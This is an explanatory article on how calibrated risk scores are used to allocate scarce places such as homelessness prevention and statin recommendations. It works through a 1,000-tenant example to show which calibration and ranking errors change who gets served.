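# Calibrated Risk Scores and the Allocation of Scarce Resources

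## Risk scores, outcome rates and limited places

A risk score is an estimate, between 0 and 1, of the probability that a person will have a particular outcome, such as losing a home or dropping out of school. The estimate may come from a statistical model or a human assessor. Hospitals, employment offices, schools and aid programmes use risk scores when they have too few places for everyone who could use one. They commonly rank people by score and work down the list until the places run out.

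A score is calibrated if, at every value it takes, it equals the rate of the outcome among people with that score. For example, 20% of people with a score of 20% have the outcome. Officials can therefore read a calibrated score as a rate and use it for planning. But a calibrated score can still be useless for choosing between people, and a score doesn't need to be well calibrated to work very well for this purpose. Much of the subject is about working out which of a score's faults matter when a service has a fixed number of places, such as 100.

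Several American programmes already ration by predicted risk. Los Angeles County's Homelessness Prevention Unit offers cash and a case manager to people from a list of residents at high predicted risk of homelessness (Blackwell, Caprara and colleagues, *Predicting and Preventing Homelessness in Los Angeles*, 2024). In Pennsylvania, Allegheny County uses a 10-point risk score to steer supportive housing towards the people most likely to need it (Allegheny County, 2026). Under a federal system that dates from 1993, unemployment offices identify claimants who are likely to exhaust their benefits and require them to use employment and training services early. Black, Smith and colleagues studied the system in Kentucky. Six jurisdictions in the San Francisco Bay Area use an online risk screener for homelessness prevention applicants, which Klingmann and Gross examine in *Serving Highest Needs*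 (2026). Outside housing and jobs, *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) lists early-warning systems for sepsis in hospitals and for dropout in Wisconsin's schools.

### Outcomes, rates and budgets

The outcome is binary, with y = 1 if it happens to a person within a stated period and y = 0 if it does not. Somebody has to decide what counts as the outcome. The Los Angeles score is the probability of homelessness in the next 18 months, according to the trade publication Smart Cities Dive, and a person counts as homeless if benefit, health or homeless-service records show it. *Preventing Eviction-Caused Homelessness through ML-Informed Distribution of Rental Assistance* (2024), which concerns predictions for tenants facing eviction, criticises the Los Angeles modelling. It argues that few homeless people use county services, so the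 records probably miss many of them. If so, a score could match the recorded rate exactly and still be lower than the real one.

The base rate is the share of the whole population that has the outcome, and the observed rate is the share among people with a given score. Blackwell and colleagues report that about 100,000 people in Los Angeles are eligible for prediction and 7% of them become homeless. On the high-risk list of about 10,000 people, they report a rate 3.5 times as high, which works out to roughly 25%. So about three in four people on the list do not become homeless. This is normal when the outcome is rare, and the California Policy Lab's *The Homelessness Prevention Unit* gives rarity as the reason scarce prevention services are hard to target.

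A place on a programme is meant to change the outcome, whereas a rain forecast does not affect the weather. Unless otherwise stated, the rates below are therefore those without the programme's help.

The budget is the fixed number of places, or sum of money, that a programme has to allocate. If places cost about the same, dividing the money by the cost of a place gives the number of places. *Early Outcomes from the Los Angeles County Homelessness Prevention Unit* (Blackwell, Caprara and colleagues, 2025) reports that the unit serves about 700 people a year at a little over $12,000 per household. *The Limits of AI-Driven Allocation* (2026) gives the budget constraint as E[T(x)] ≤ β, where x is what the programme knows about a person, T(x) is 1 for people who get a place and 0 for everyone else, and β is the share of the population that the budget covers.

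The cut-off is the score above which people are in line for a place. A programme can fix it in advance. In the Bay Area, applicants have priority if their screener score is above a threshold or if they have been homeless in the past two years. Klingmann and Gross found that 61% of about 55,000 applications between May 2021 and July 2025 met at least one of these conditions. A fixed threshold does not limit how many people pass it, so the programme may still have to choose among them.

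The alternative is to let the cut-off fall wherever the budget runs out. Under the U.S. Department of Labor's procedure for unemployment claimants, a state that uses a statistical model ranks them from highest to lowest probability of exhausting their benefits. The benefit office and the service provider then agree on how many claimants the provider can serve. Often many people share a score, and the places run out partway through a group. Black and colleagues report that Kentucky held a lottery only within that group. Los Angeles County draws lots from its entire high-risk list, so the score determines only who enters the draw. This also gives the county a randomised trial, with results due in 2027.

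### One thousand tenants

Suppose that 1,000 tenants may lose their homes within a year and a programme has places for 100 of them, so β is 0.1. The tenants fall into three risk classes, and half of each class lives in the North district and half in the South.

| Class | People | North | South | True rate | Expected outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 50 | 50 | 40% | 40 |
| B | 200 | 100 | 100 | 20% | 40 |
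| C | 700 | 350 | 350 | 5% | 35 |
| All | 1,000 | 500 | 500 | 11.5% | 115 |

The true rate is the share of people in a class who would lose their homes without help. Class A has 40 expected losses, though by chance the actual number might be 36 or 45 in any single year. Adding up the classes gives 115 expected losses, a base rate of 11.5%. Members of class C have an eighth of the risk of class A members, but they account for 35 of the 115 expected losses because there are so many of them.

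In this basic version, both districts have the same rates. The districts are kept separate because a score can be accurate in one and wrong in the other.

### Calibration, from rain to rent

Let p(x) be the score of a person with record x. The score is calibrated if

E[y | p(x) = v] = v, for every value v that the score takes.

E means the average over the population, and the vertical bar means "among people for whom". Since y is always 0 or 1, its average is the share of people who have the outcome. The equation therefore requires the observed rate among people with score v to equal v. Gopalan and Hu (2025) state the definition in this form in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*. For the tenants, scores of 0.40 for everyone in class A, 0.20 in class B and 0.05 in class C satisfy the equation.

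The calibration curve c(p) gives the observed rate among people with score p. For a calibrated score, the curve is the diagonal c(p) = p. The score is too high where the curve is below the diagonal and too low where it is above. If a model gave a score of 0.30 to every class B tenant and to nobody else, c(0.30) would be 0.20, the observed rate in class B.

These ideas come from weather forecasting, where forecasters make the same kind of statement every day and soon learn whether it rained. W. E. Cooke's 1906 work was long considered the first explicit treatment of uncertainty in weather forecasts, but Murphy (1998), in *The early history of probability forecasts*, reports that parts of the reasoning are older. By 1920 the Weather Bureau office at Roswell, New Mexico, was including numerical probabilities in its forecasts for the Pecos Valley. Brier (1950), a Weather Bureau meteorologist,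 published a recognisable calibration check in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. He grouped 85 rain forecasts into bands by stated probability and compared each band with the share of occasions on which it rained. The stated and observed probabilities were related, but Brier concluded that the forecaster should adjust the scale.

The US National Weather Service began issuing rain probabilities to the public nationwide in 1965. As a result, meteorology is one of the few fields with very large sets of probability forecasts that have been evaluated in detail, as *Probability forecasting in meteorology* points out. The statistician A. P. Dawid drew on this tradition to define calibration by long-run results: when a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 30% chance, 30% of them occur. Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) calls the plot of observed proportion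 against stated probability the "empirical calibration curve".

Dawid saw it as an advantage that calibration does not require anyone to know the "true" probability of rain on a particular day, or even to believe that there is one. But calibration is a property only of groups. A tenant with a score of 20% will either lose the home or keep it, and neither outcome shows whether the score was right.

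Two calibrated scores can therefore disagree about the same person. In Gopalan and Hu's example, one calibrated predictor may put tomorrow's chance of rain at 60% and another at 30%, because each averages over a different set of days. The same can happen with the tenants. A model that can tell all three classes apart gives a tenant in class B a 20% risk of losing their home. A cruder model that recognises class A but cannot separate B from C gives the same tenant 8.3%, because 75 of the 900 people in those two classes will lose their homes. A model with no information about individual tenants gives 11.5%. All three scores are calibrated, so calibration cannot determine which one is the tenant's real risk.

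### Calibration and ranking ability

Ranking ability, which statisticians call discrimination, is how well a score ranks people who will have the outcome above those who will not. A common measure is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen person who has the outcome scores higher than a randomly chosen person who does not, with ties counting as half. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ordering gives 1. A score that gives each tenant the true rate of their class has an AUC of about 0.74.

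If all 1,000 tenants receive the same score of 11.5%, the score is calibrated, because the observed rate among them is also 11.5%. But it cannot rank them, so its AUC is 0.5. A programme using it would have to fill its 100 places by lot and would reach 11.5 expected losses on average, while class A alone contains 40. Dawid uses a forecaster of this type to show that calibration alone does not make a forecast good, as do Gopalan and Hu. Brier noted in 1950 that agreement between stated and observed probabilities does not establish how useful forecasts are, because their usefulness also depends on how often they move towards 0% or 100%, where the most useful forecasts generally lie.

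The opposite failure is a model that ranks people perfectly but gives them inaccurate probabilities. Suppose, unrealistically, that a model could foresee exactly which 115 tenants will lose their homes, and that it gave each of them a score of 0.2 and the other 885 a score of 0.1. All 100 places would go to people who were about to lose their homes. But the scores are badly wrong as probabilities, since the observed rate is 100% among people with a score of 0.2 and zero among people with 0.1. An official who took the scores at face value would expect 20 losses among the 100 people served, when without help there would have been 100. Checking the average would not reveal the error either, because the mean score is just over 11%, very close to the base rate.

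No real model predicts that accurately, but milder versions of the same fault are easy to produce. Halving every score in the class-based version, to 20%, 10% and 2.5%, makes all three scores miscalibrated but leaves the AUC at 0.74, because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores.

Some agencies do not report risk scores as probabilities. In Allegheny County's housing assessment, separate models estimate the probability of several outcomes, including a psychiatric inpatient stay and four or more emergency-room visits, and the county weights and combines the results into a whole number from 1 to 10. Because this number is not a probability, the county has to publish observed rates next to it to explain what it means. Among people with a score of 10, 29% had a psychiatric inpatient stay, against a base rate of 12%. The AUC for that outcome is 0.71, a little below the AUC that the three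 classes of tenants would give.

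## Why a calibrated score can be read as an expected outcome rate

A calibrated score is an expected outcome rate, so officials can add scores, average them and compare them with the cost of a place. Each use has a short proof, but depends on a condition that is easy to break without noticing.

### Adding up scores

If the score is calibrated, then among 200 tenants who each score 20%, 40 will lose their homes on average, which is also the sum of their scores. The same holds for any other score, and both the expected losses and the scores can be added across groups. If a programme gave 200 places to the 100 tenants in class A, who score 40%, and to half of class B, 100 tenants who score 20%, drawn by lot, their scores would add up to 100 × 0.40 + 100 × 0.20 = 60. Without help, 60 of these 200 people would be expected to lose their homes, a rate of 30%, which is also their mean score.

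In symbols, let w(p) be the chance that a person with score p gets a place. It is 1 above the cut-off, 0 below it, and a fraction where the programme holds a lottery. Then

E[w(p) y] = E[w(p) E[y | p]] = E[w(p) p].

The first step is valid because everyone with the same score has the same w, so we can average outcomes within each score before applying w. The second step is the definition of calibration. Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making*, write the difference between the first and last expressions as E[w(p)(y − p)], which is zero for every w if the score is calibrated. Conversely, if the difference is zero for every w, it is zero for a w that picks out a single score, so the observed rate at that score equals the score.

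These are expected numbers. If tenants' outcomes are independent, the number of losses among 100 tenants at 40% risk has a standard deviation of about 5, so a year with 33 or 47 losses would not be evidence against the score.

This reading assumes that w depends on the score and on nothing else that bears on the outcome. Suppose the programme uses the cruder model that gives everyone in classes B and C a score of 8.3%, and a caseworker hand-picks 100 people from that group. If the caseworker picks only members of class B, the scores predict 8.3 losses, but the expected number is 20. The score is still calibrated for the whole group, but the caseworker used information that the model did not. A lottery among people with equal scores, like Kentucky's, avoids this problem because a random draw carries no information about anyone's risk. Take-up can cause the same problem, because people who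 accept an offer of help may be worse off than those with the same score who ignore it.

### Acting on a score

Officials also have to decide what to do about each person, and the right decision depends on the stakes as well as the risk. In Gopalan and Hu's example, carrying an umbrella on a dry day is a loss of 0.1, and going without one in the rain is a loss of 0.9. If the chance of rain is v, the expected loss is 0.1(1 − v) with the umbrella and 0.9v without it, so carrying it is better when v is above 0.1. Someone planning an outdoor party would apply a different threshold to the same forecast.

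More generally, a decision-maker has a set of possible actions and a payoff u(a, y) that depends on the action a and the outcome y. Somebody who believes that the outcome has probability v will choose the best response,

σ(v) = the action a that maximises v u(a, 1) + (1 − v) u(a, 0).

According to a theorem in Gopalan and Hu's survey, if a score is calibrated, then for every payoff, treating the score as the true probability and choosing σ(p) gives an average payoff at least as high as any other way of turning that score into actions. Conversely, a score with this property for every payoff is calibrated.

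The first half follows from looking at one score at a time. A rule that sees only the score has to treat everyone with score v alike. If it gives them all action a, their average payoff is

c(v) u(a, 1) + (1 − c(v)) u(a, 0),

where c(v) is their observed rate. The best action is therefore σ(c(v)), the best response to the observed rate. When the score is calibrated, c(v) = v, so the best action is σ(v), which is what a trusting decision-maker does anyway. A rule that is best at every score is also best overall.

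For the second half it's enough to find one payoff that punishes every departure from calibration. Gopalan and Hu use a quadratic one. The action is to announce a number a between 0 and 1, and the payoff is 1 − (a − y)². Among people with observed rate c, the average payoff works out as

1 − c(1 − c) − (a − c)²,

which is highest at a = c. A decision-maker who trusts the score announces p instead and loses (p − c(p))². Averaged over the population, the loss is E[(p − c(p))²], and this can be zero only if the score equals the observed rate, apart from scores that practically nobody has.

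The same errors can show up in ordinary yes-or-no decisions. Take the model that scores class B at 30% when the observed rate is 20%, and suppose a place is worth giving only to people whose risk is above 25%. An official who trusts the score gives places to all 200 members of class B and loses, on average, 0.05 of an outcome on each. The error would do no harm if the threshold were 10% or 50%. Hu and Wu's calibration decision loss, discussed later, is the most that anyone with payoffs between 0 and 1 can lose by trusting a score.

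Gopalan and colleagues trace this characterisation of calibration to Foster and Vohra's 1998 work. They divide what a calibrated score offers into "no regrets", which is the theorem, and "no surprises", which extends the adding-up result. "No surprises" means that the average payoff a decision-maker expects from reading the scores equals the average payoff they receive. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, proves both for outcomes with more than two possible values, and points out that a decision based on a calibrated score is generally optimal only on average and may be wrong for a particular case. The theorem is about how best to use a given score, even one that reveals little.

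### Filling a fixed number of places

The theorem applies to decisions that can each be made separately, such as whether to carry an umbrella. It does not directly cover a programme with 100 places, where giving one tenant a place means refusing another.

Suppose the programme aims to serve as many as possible of the people who would otherwise lose their homes. *The Limits of AI-Driven Allocation* writes this as choosing T to maximise E[T(x) y] while keeping E[T(x)] within β. The best rule is to serve people in descending order of risk until the places run out.

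The proof compares two people. Suppose a proposed list includes Ben, whose risk is 20%, and leaves out Ana, whose risk is 40%. Giving Ben's place to Ana raises the expected number of outcomes reached by 0.2 without using another place, so no list with such a pair can be the best. In a list without such a pair, everyone who gets a place has at least as high a risk as everyone who does not. Choosing people in order from highest risk to lowest produces this list. Swapping two people with equal risks doesn't change the expected number of outcomes reached, so a lottery can settle ties.

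The paper proves this for the best risk estimate that the available records allow. An official who has only a calibrated score can make the same swaps using that score, because the scores of any group chosen by score add up to the group's expected outcomes. This gives the best result possible with that score, though a finer score might do better. With 200 places, the cruder model would fill the second hundred by lot from classes B and C together and reach 48.3 expected losses, compared with 60 for the three-class model. The difference comes from grouping loss, which is the spread of true risk among people who share a score.

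| Places | Who gets them, by calibrated score | Expected outcomes reached | By lottery among all 1,000 | Added by one more place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Half of A | 20 | 5.75 | 0.40 |
| 100 | All of A | 40 | 11.5 | 0.20 |
| 200 | A and half of B | 60 | 23 | 0.20 |
| 300 | A and B | 80 | 34.5 | 0.05 |
| 500 | A, B and 200 of C | 90 | 57.5 | 0.05 |

With 100 places, allocating by score reaches about three and a half times as many expected losses as a lottery. The advantage narrows as the number of places grows, and disappears when there is a place for everyone. "Reached" here means only that a person who would have lost their home gets a place, whether or not the place saves the home.

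### The price of the last place

The theorem can be connected to the budget rule by replacing the limit on places with a deduction for each place used. Suppose the programme could have as many places as it liked, but each one subtracted λ from its total of outcomes reached. Serving a tenant would then have a payoff of y − λ, and refusing one a payoff of 0. Each tenant would be a separate decision, as in the umbrella example, and the best response to a calibrated score would be to serve anyone who scores above λ. With λ = 0.30, the programme would serve class A and nobody else, which is also what it does with a budget of 100 places and no deduction.

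This works for any budget. Choose λ so that the people above it, plus if necessary some of those exactly at it, fill the share β. Call this rule T\*. For any other rule T that uses the same score and stays within the budget,

E[T y] = E[T (y − λ)] + λ E[T] ≤ E[T\* (y − λ)] + λβ = E[T\* y].

The inequality holds because, by the theorem, no rule can beat the best response when the payoff is y − λ, and because T cannot use more than β of the places. So the best response to this payoff reaches at least as many outcomes as any rival rule.

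The price is also the cut-off, and it measures how much the last place adds to the total. With 150 places, the cut-off falls inside class B, and adding or removing one place changes the total by 0.20. With exactly 100 places, removing one would lower the total by 0.40 and adding one would raise it by 0.20, and any price between 0.20 and 0.40 gives the same list. *The Limits of AI-Driven Allocation* gives a more general formula for a programme that can also check some people's true status before allocating. In that formula, when there are no checks, the value of a slightly larger budget equals the risk at the cut-off.

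An official can use a calibrated score to estimate the cost of a program's last place per person reached who would otherwise have the outcome. At Los Angeles's cost of a little over $12,000 per household, that figure is about $60,000 if the place goes to someone with a 20% risk and $240,000 if it goes to a member of class C. The estimate helps the official decide whether to ask for more places.

Unlike the inconvenience of carrying an umbrella, the cut-off depends on who else applies. If another 50 people with a 40% risk applied for the 100 places, the cut-off would rise to 0.40 and the programme would have to draw lots within class A. Each member of class A would then have a two-in-three chance of a place instead of a guaranteed one, even though their own score had not changed.

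### Why the top of the list can disappoint

*The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that if people take value estimates at face value and choose the option with the highest one, that option is worth less on average than its estimate, even if the estimates are unbiased. This happens because the highest estimate is probably partly due to luck. If three options are all worth zero, and their estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages about 0.85. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected some of the paper's simulated figures but kept the finding that the shortfall shrinks as the true values move further apart.

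Yet the adding-up result implies that the top 100 people on a calibrated list have, on average, exactly the outcome rate that their scores predict. The two results are compatible because "unbiased" and "calibrated" are different properties:

- Unbiased: E[estimate | truth] = truth. Repeated estimates of the same option average out to its true value.
- Calibrated: E[truth | estimate] = estimate. Options with the same estimate have true values that average out to that estimate.

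Selection works on the estimates, so it is the second property that protects against disappointment.

Suppose the 1,000 tenants live in 100 buildings of ten, each with one tenant from class A, two from B and seven from C. Every building then has the same expected rate, 11.5%. An official who doesn't know this scores each building by the share of its tenants who lost their homes last year. The scores are unbiased, since each building's rate would average 11.5% over many years. But in any one year, about three in ten tenants in the ten worst buildings will lose their homes. The official gives the 100 places to those buildings and expects about 30 losses without help, when the expected number is 11 or 12. This chooses tenants no better than a lottery would. If the official later compared the programme's results with the 30, the Programme would be credited with preventing 18 or 19 losses that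 would not have happened even without help.

Small groups are especially prone to this because their rates vary the most. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) reports that in Pennsylvania, six of the 50 top-scoring schools were among the smallest 3% in the state, four times their proportional share. Very small units also tend to appear at the bottom of such lists.

The usual remedy is shrinkage, which means pulling each noisy estimate towards the overall average. A simple version is

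shrunken rate = average + k × (raw rate − average),

where k is the variance of the true rates divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the noise. In the example above there are no true differences between buildings, so k is 0 and every building gets 11.5%. If the true rates had a standard deviation of ten percentage points, about as much as the noise in a ten-tenant rate, k would be about a half and a raw rate of 30% would shrink to about 21%. Smith and Winkler's own solution, quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, is the full Bayesian form of this: start with a prior distribution for the true values, update it with the estimates, and rank the options by the resulting averages. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, use a related method at Meta, where the experiments that teams select for launch tend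 to have inflated effect estimates. Their method sets the amount of shrinkage separately for each experiment.

Even with calibrated scores, a programme that chooses among several services for each person can overestimate its gains. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, studied algorithms that send refugees to the city where a model predicts the best chance of a job. They built a simulated population in which no assignment could beat a random one. A standard evaluation, which uses model predictions to estimate what would have happened under the new assignment, still estimated employment gains of around 60%. Published studies of real refugee data had reported gains of 22–75%. Bansak and colleagues, who produced one of those earlier estimates, responded with new estimates that do not depend on a model and still show gains.

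In one of Bastani and colleagues' theoretical examples, the benefit of a treatment rises steadily with the dose, then drops sharply just before the maximum dose, where it is zero. A straight line fits nearly all the data and so looks accurate, but using it to choose the dose leads to the maximum. Choosing the option with the highest predicted benefit for each person favours options whose benefit the model overestimates.

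This does not contradict the adding-up result, which covers people chosen by one score alone. Knowing that a city ranked first for a particular refugee adds information beyond the city's score, because a city is more likely to rank first when its score is too high. A housing programme that ranks tenants for one kind of place can rely on a calibrated score. A programme that uses three predictions to choose between cash, legal help and a case manager for each tenant should check its predicted gains against a randomised trial.

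### One person, several numbers

All of these guarantees are about averages over people who share a score. When places are limited, a class B tenant's chance of getting one depends heavily on which of the three calibrated models the programme uses. The tenant's scores under these models are 20%, 8.3% and 11.5%. With 150 places, the three-class model leaves 50 for the 200 members of class B, so each has a 25% chance of a place. The cruder model spreads the same 50 places over 900 people, so the tenant's chance is 5.6%. Under the model with no information, it is 15%. The three allocations reach 50, 44.2 and 17.25 expected losses, so the programme has good reason to prefer the first.

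It is difficult to settle on one right probability for a person, which philosophers call the reference class problem. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) illustrates it with the probability that a woman named Alice will die within 12 months. We could use the death rate in a group that includes Alice, but she belongs to many groups with different rates, and none is obviously the right one. Calibrating a model within many overlapping groups, or multicalibration, narrows the choice, but two such models can fit the data on all of those groups equally well and still disagree widely about individuals. *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* (2010) goes further and argues that people may have no unique risk for a model to find.

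Models can disagree widely about the same patient's risk. Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, trained 59,400 models to estimate the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant and applied them to the same 100 patients. The models differed in method, in how they defined measurements such as tumour size, in which of three hospitals supplied the data, and in the sample used for training. With training samples of 10,000, the middle 95% of a patient's estimates spanned 39 percentage points on average, and for one patient they spanned 99. When only the sample varied, the average span was 4 points. On average, 11% of the models placed a patient on the opposite side of the 10% threshold for surgery from the majority.

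Part of that spread must be ordinary error rather than a reference class problem, because every model used the same six predictors and some models were built on data from a different hospital's patients. The experiment does show that models can perform well across a population and still give very unstable numbers for individuals. Their average AUC was 0.92 to 0.93, far above anything in the tenant example.

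Defenders of calibration often say it makes a score mean the same thing for everyone who receives it. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) objects that this holds for individuals only if the groups used for calibration include the right reference class for each of them. Anyone who knew how to find those classes would already know what the scores meant for individuals and would not need calibration's guarantee. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) replies that the reference class problem isn't really a problem, because we can choose a method that is calibrated on the sets we care about.

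The reply is mostly right for allocation, because a programme's planning depends on group rates, which it can test. When two scores disagree, the programme can check the observed rate among the people they disagree about. Among the 200 tenants whom one model puts at 20% and the other at 8.3%, the observed rate is 20%, which is a reason to use the first model even though both are calibrated. Barreñada and colleagues likewise think that usefulness across a population is enough to justify using a model, provided that clinicians acknowledge the uncertainty when they talk to patients. The objection still limits what an official can tell a tenant who has just missed out on a place. "Your risk is 8.3%" claims too much, but the official can say that about 75 of the 900 people whom the model cannot distinguish from this tenant would be expected to lose their homes.

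## Which score errors change the allocation

Suppose the model doubles every tenant's score, so that class A scores 0.80, class B 0.40 and class C 0.10. The classes are still in the right order, so the programme gives its 100 places to the same 100 people, all from class A. The error affects only the forecast. Officials who add up the scores would forecast 80 losses among these people without help, when the expected number is 40.

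With a fixed number of places, changing the scores without changing their order does not affect who gets a place, whether the change doubles the scores, halves them or squares them. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) likewise notes that when a model answers only the cases where its confidence is highest, rescaling the confidence scores without reordering them does not change which cases it answers. Kent, Paulus and colleagues, writing about ventilators during the Covid-19 pandemic, concluded that calibration matters less than ranking when resources are scarce, because capacity sets the threshold.

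The scores must still preserve the full order of risks, though. A score can't exceed 1, so a model that multiplied every risk by five would give everyone in classes A and B a score of 1. Breaking that tie with a lottery among those 300 people would reach about 27 expected losses instead of 40.

### An error in one district

Now suppose the scores are correct in the North but 0.4 times the true risk in the South. This could happen if the model relies on court records and the South's courts report fewer of them.

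| Group | People | True rate | Score | Places (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North A | 50 | 40% | 0.40 | 50 |
| North B | 100 | 20% | 0.20 | 50 |
| South A | 50 | 40% | 0.16 | 0 |
| South B | 100 | 20% | 0.08 | 0 |
| North C | 350 | 5% | 0.05 | 0 |
| South C | 350 | 5% | 0.02 | 0 |

Class A in the South now ranks below class B in the North, so fifty places go to the wrong group and the programme reaches 30 expected losses instead of 40.

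The usual summary statistics barely reveal this. The expected calibration error (ECE), the average absolute gap between score and observed rate, is 0.115 for the doubled scores and 0.0345 for these, so the harmless error is more than three times as large as the harmful one by this measure. The AUC falls only from 0.74 to 0.73, even though the programme reaches a quarter fewer losses.

*Aligning Data-Driven Predictors with Allocation* (2026) gives an extreme example. A model ranks N candidates for one place, putting the worst candidate first and ordering the rest correctly. It gets N − 1 of the N(N − 1)/2 pairs wrong, or 2/N of them. With 1,000 candidates, it ranks 99.8% of pairs correctly, but the place goes to the worst candidate.

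Officials would not find the South's error by checking only the tenants who received places. The scores of those 100 tenants add up to 30, exactly the number expected to lose their homes without help. With the doubled scores, the total differs from the expected number by 40. *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* (2026) proves that when a programme selects people by a threshold on the score, the gap between predicted and expected outcomes among those selected is at most the calibration error, with both measured as shares of the population. This limits the forecast error but does not identify the people the programme should have served instead. The South's error appears among the tenants who missed out, where the 50 members of class A have scores that add up to 8, but 20 of them would be expected to lose their homes.

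### Displaced places

To find the loss from a faulty list, compare it with the best list of the same length. Pair each person wrongly left out with a person wrongly included, and write r for true risk. Then

loss = Σ (r of the person left out − r of the person included),

with one term for each displaced place. It doesn't matter who is paired with whom, because only the totals count. In the example the loss is 50 × (0.40 − 0.20) = 10.

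People on both lists cancel out, so errors in their scores do no harm, however large. The same is true of people on neither list. This is why doubling is harmless even though it adds 40 percentage points to the score of everyone in class A.

The formula also gives an upper limit on the loss. If every score is within ε of the true risk, a person who takes somebody else's place can have a true risk at most 2ε lower, because their score must be at least as high. For example, if no score is off by more than 5 percentage points, each such replacement reduces the total true risk of the people who receive places by at most 0.10, and 100 replacements reduce it by at most 10.

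The South's low scores do harm only if they are low enough to change who gets a place. If the model multiplied them by 0.6, class A in the South would score 0.24, still above class B in the North, and the 100 places would go to the right people. If it multiplied them by 0.5, the two groups would tie at 0.20. The programme would then have to draw lots between them for 50 places, and it would reach about 33 losses.

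The number of places matters just as much. With the factor back at 0.4:

| Places | Reached with correct scores | Reached with faulty scores | Loss | South's places, correct scores | South's places, faulty scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| 100 | 40 | 30 | 10 | 50 | 0 |
| 150 | 50 | 40 | 10 | 75 | 0 |
| 200 | 60 | 60 | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| 300 | 80 | 80 | 0 | 150 | 150 |

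The South's places under correct scores are averages, since the programme draws lots among ties. With 200 places, the loss is zero because everyone in class A gets a place and the other 100 places go to class B, but all of those class B places go to the North. With 50 places, the South gets none and the total is still as high as possible. So a zero loss means only that the programme reaches as many expected losses as it can, and tenants in the South may still have a serious complaint.

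Some researchers measure score errors only where they could affect the selection. *Multiple-Choice Secretary Problem with Predictions* (2026) studies how to choose several candidates who arrive one at a time, and notes that the largest prediction error can be big even when the predicted top group is the best possible choice. Its alternative measure uses the lowest predicted value in that group as a cut-off, and counts an error only if someone in the group has a true value below the cut-off or someone outside it has a true value above. With 100 places, the measure counts an error for class A in the South, whose true risk of 0.40 is above the cut-off of 0.20. It would also count errors in the doubled scores, because the cut-off there is 0.80 and everyone served has a true risk of 0.40. The measure therefore works best for scores that are on roughly the right scale.

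### Fixed cut-offs

When a programme fixes its cut-off in advance, the size of the scores matters even if their order is perfect. With a cut-off of 0.30 and correct scores, the 100 members of class A qualify for the 100 places. Doubling the scores puts class B at 0.40, so 300 people qualify. If the programme then ranks them, it still serves class A but must turn away 200 people who were told they qualified. If it serves them in order of application, and that order is unrelated to risk, it reaches about 27 expected losses instead of 40.

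This combination of a threshold and limited capacity is common. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes tools in health care, education and public services that trigger outreach to everyone above a threshold. *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models* (Singh, Shah and Vickers) gives a way to calculate a model's net benefit when resources are limited. Net benefit weighs the people who are rightly treated against those who are wrongly treated.

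A change in the scale of risk scores can change how many people are selected at a fixed cut-off, even when the ranking is about as good. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, compare two British models of 10-year cardiovascular risk, using a study of 2 million patients. The models rank patients almost equally well, with an AUC of 0.771 for QRISK2-2011 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham, but QRISK2-2011 was well calibrated while NICE Framingham overestimated risk. At the traditional cut-off of 20%, QRISK2-2011 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and NICE Framingham would select 206.

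American doctors have recently faced a change in the other direction. They use a patient's predicted 10-year risk of heart attack or stroke to decide whether to recommend a statin. The score introduced in 2013, the Pooled Cohort Equations, tends to overestimate that risk, and a newer score, PREVENT, gives much lower estimates. Wright, McCoy and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk Equations on Statin Eligibility by Subgroup*, calculated both scores for 50,123 primary care patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. The mean was 7.5% on the old equations and 3.6% on PREVENT. Among patients not already taking statins, switching to PREVENT while keeping the old cut-off of 7.5% would reduce the number eligible from 9,541 to 2,079. Lowering the cut-off to 3% would increase eligibility by 27.5% compared with the old equations.

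Changing the cut-off along with the score can restore the number of people recommended treatment without selecting the same people. *Impact of the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline on ASCVD Reclassification and Statin Recommendations* (Saldivar Murphy, Hershey et al., 2026) applied both scores to 6,098 adults followed for about 10 years. Under the old score with a 7.5% cut-off, 55.2% qualified for a statin recommendation, compared with 50.4% under PREVENT with the guideline's new 5% cut-off. The two scores rank people about equally well, with C-statistics (a version of the AUC for outcomes that occur over time) of 0.730 and 0.727. Yet 506 people lost their recommendation and 215 others gained one, which shows that scores can rank about equally well overall and still put people in a different order.

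The displaced-places formula suggests that little was lost in this exchange. Of the people who lost a recommendation, 4.9% later had a heart attack, stroke or related death. The rate among those who gained one was 5.6% (12 events in 215 people, from the study's counts). Moving 100 recommendations from the first group to the second would therefore cover less than one extra event.

Statin use makes it harder to tell which of the two scores is miscalibrated, because statins lower the rate of heart attacks and strokes, and some people in these studies took them. *PREVENT and PCE Models for Estimating ASCVD Risk Stratified by Statin Exposure* found that among patients who had not taken statins, PREVENT underestimated the risk and the old equations came closer, except in the highest risk group. A doctor deciding whether to start a statin needs to know the patient's risk without one, just as the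 housing programme needs to know the rate without its help.

### Unequal costs

Scale also matters when some people cost more to help than others. The programme should then rank people by risk per unit of cost. Suppose one tenant owes one month's rent and has a risk of 0.15, while another owes three months' rent and has a risk of 0.30. The first tenant ranks higher, with a risk of 0.15 per month's rent compared with 0.10 for the second. With three months' rent to spend, the programme could help three tenants like the first, who together account for 0.45 expected losses, or one like the second, who accounts for 0.30.

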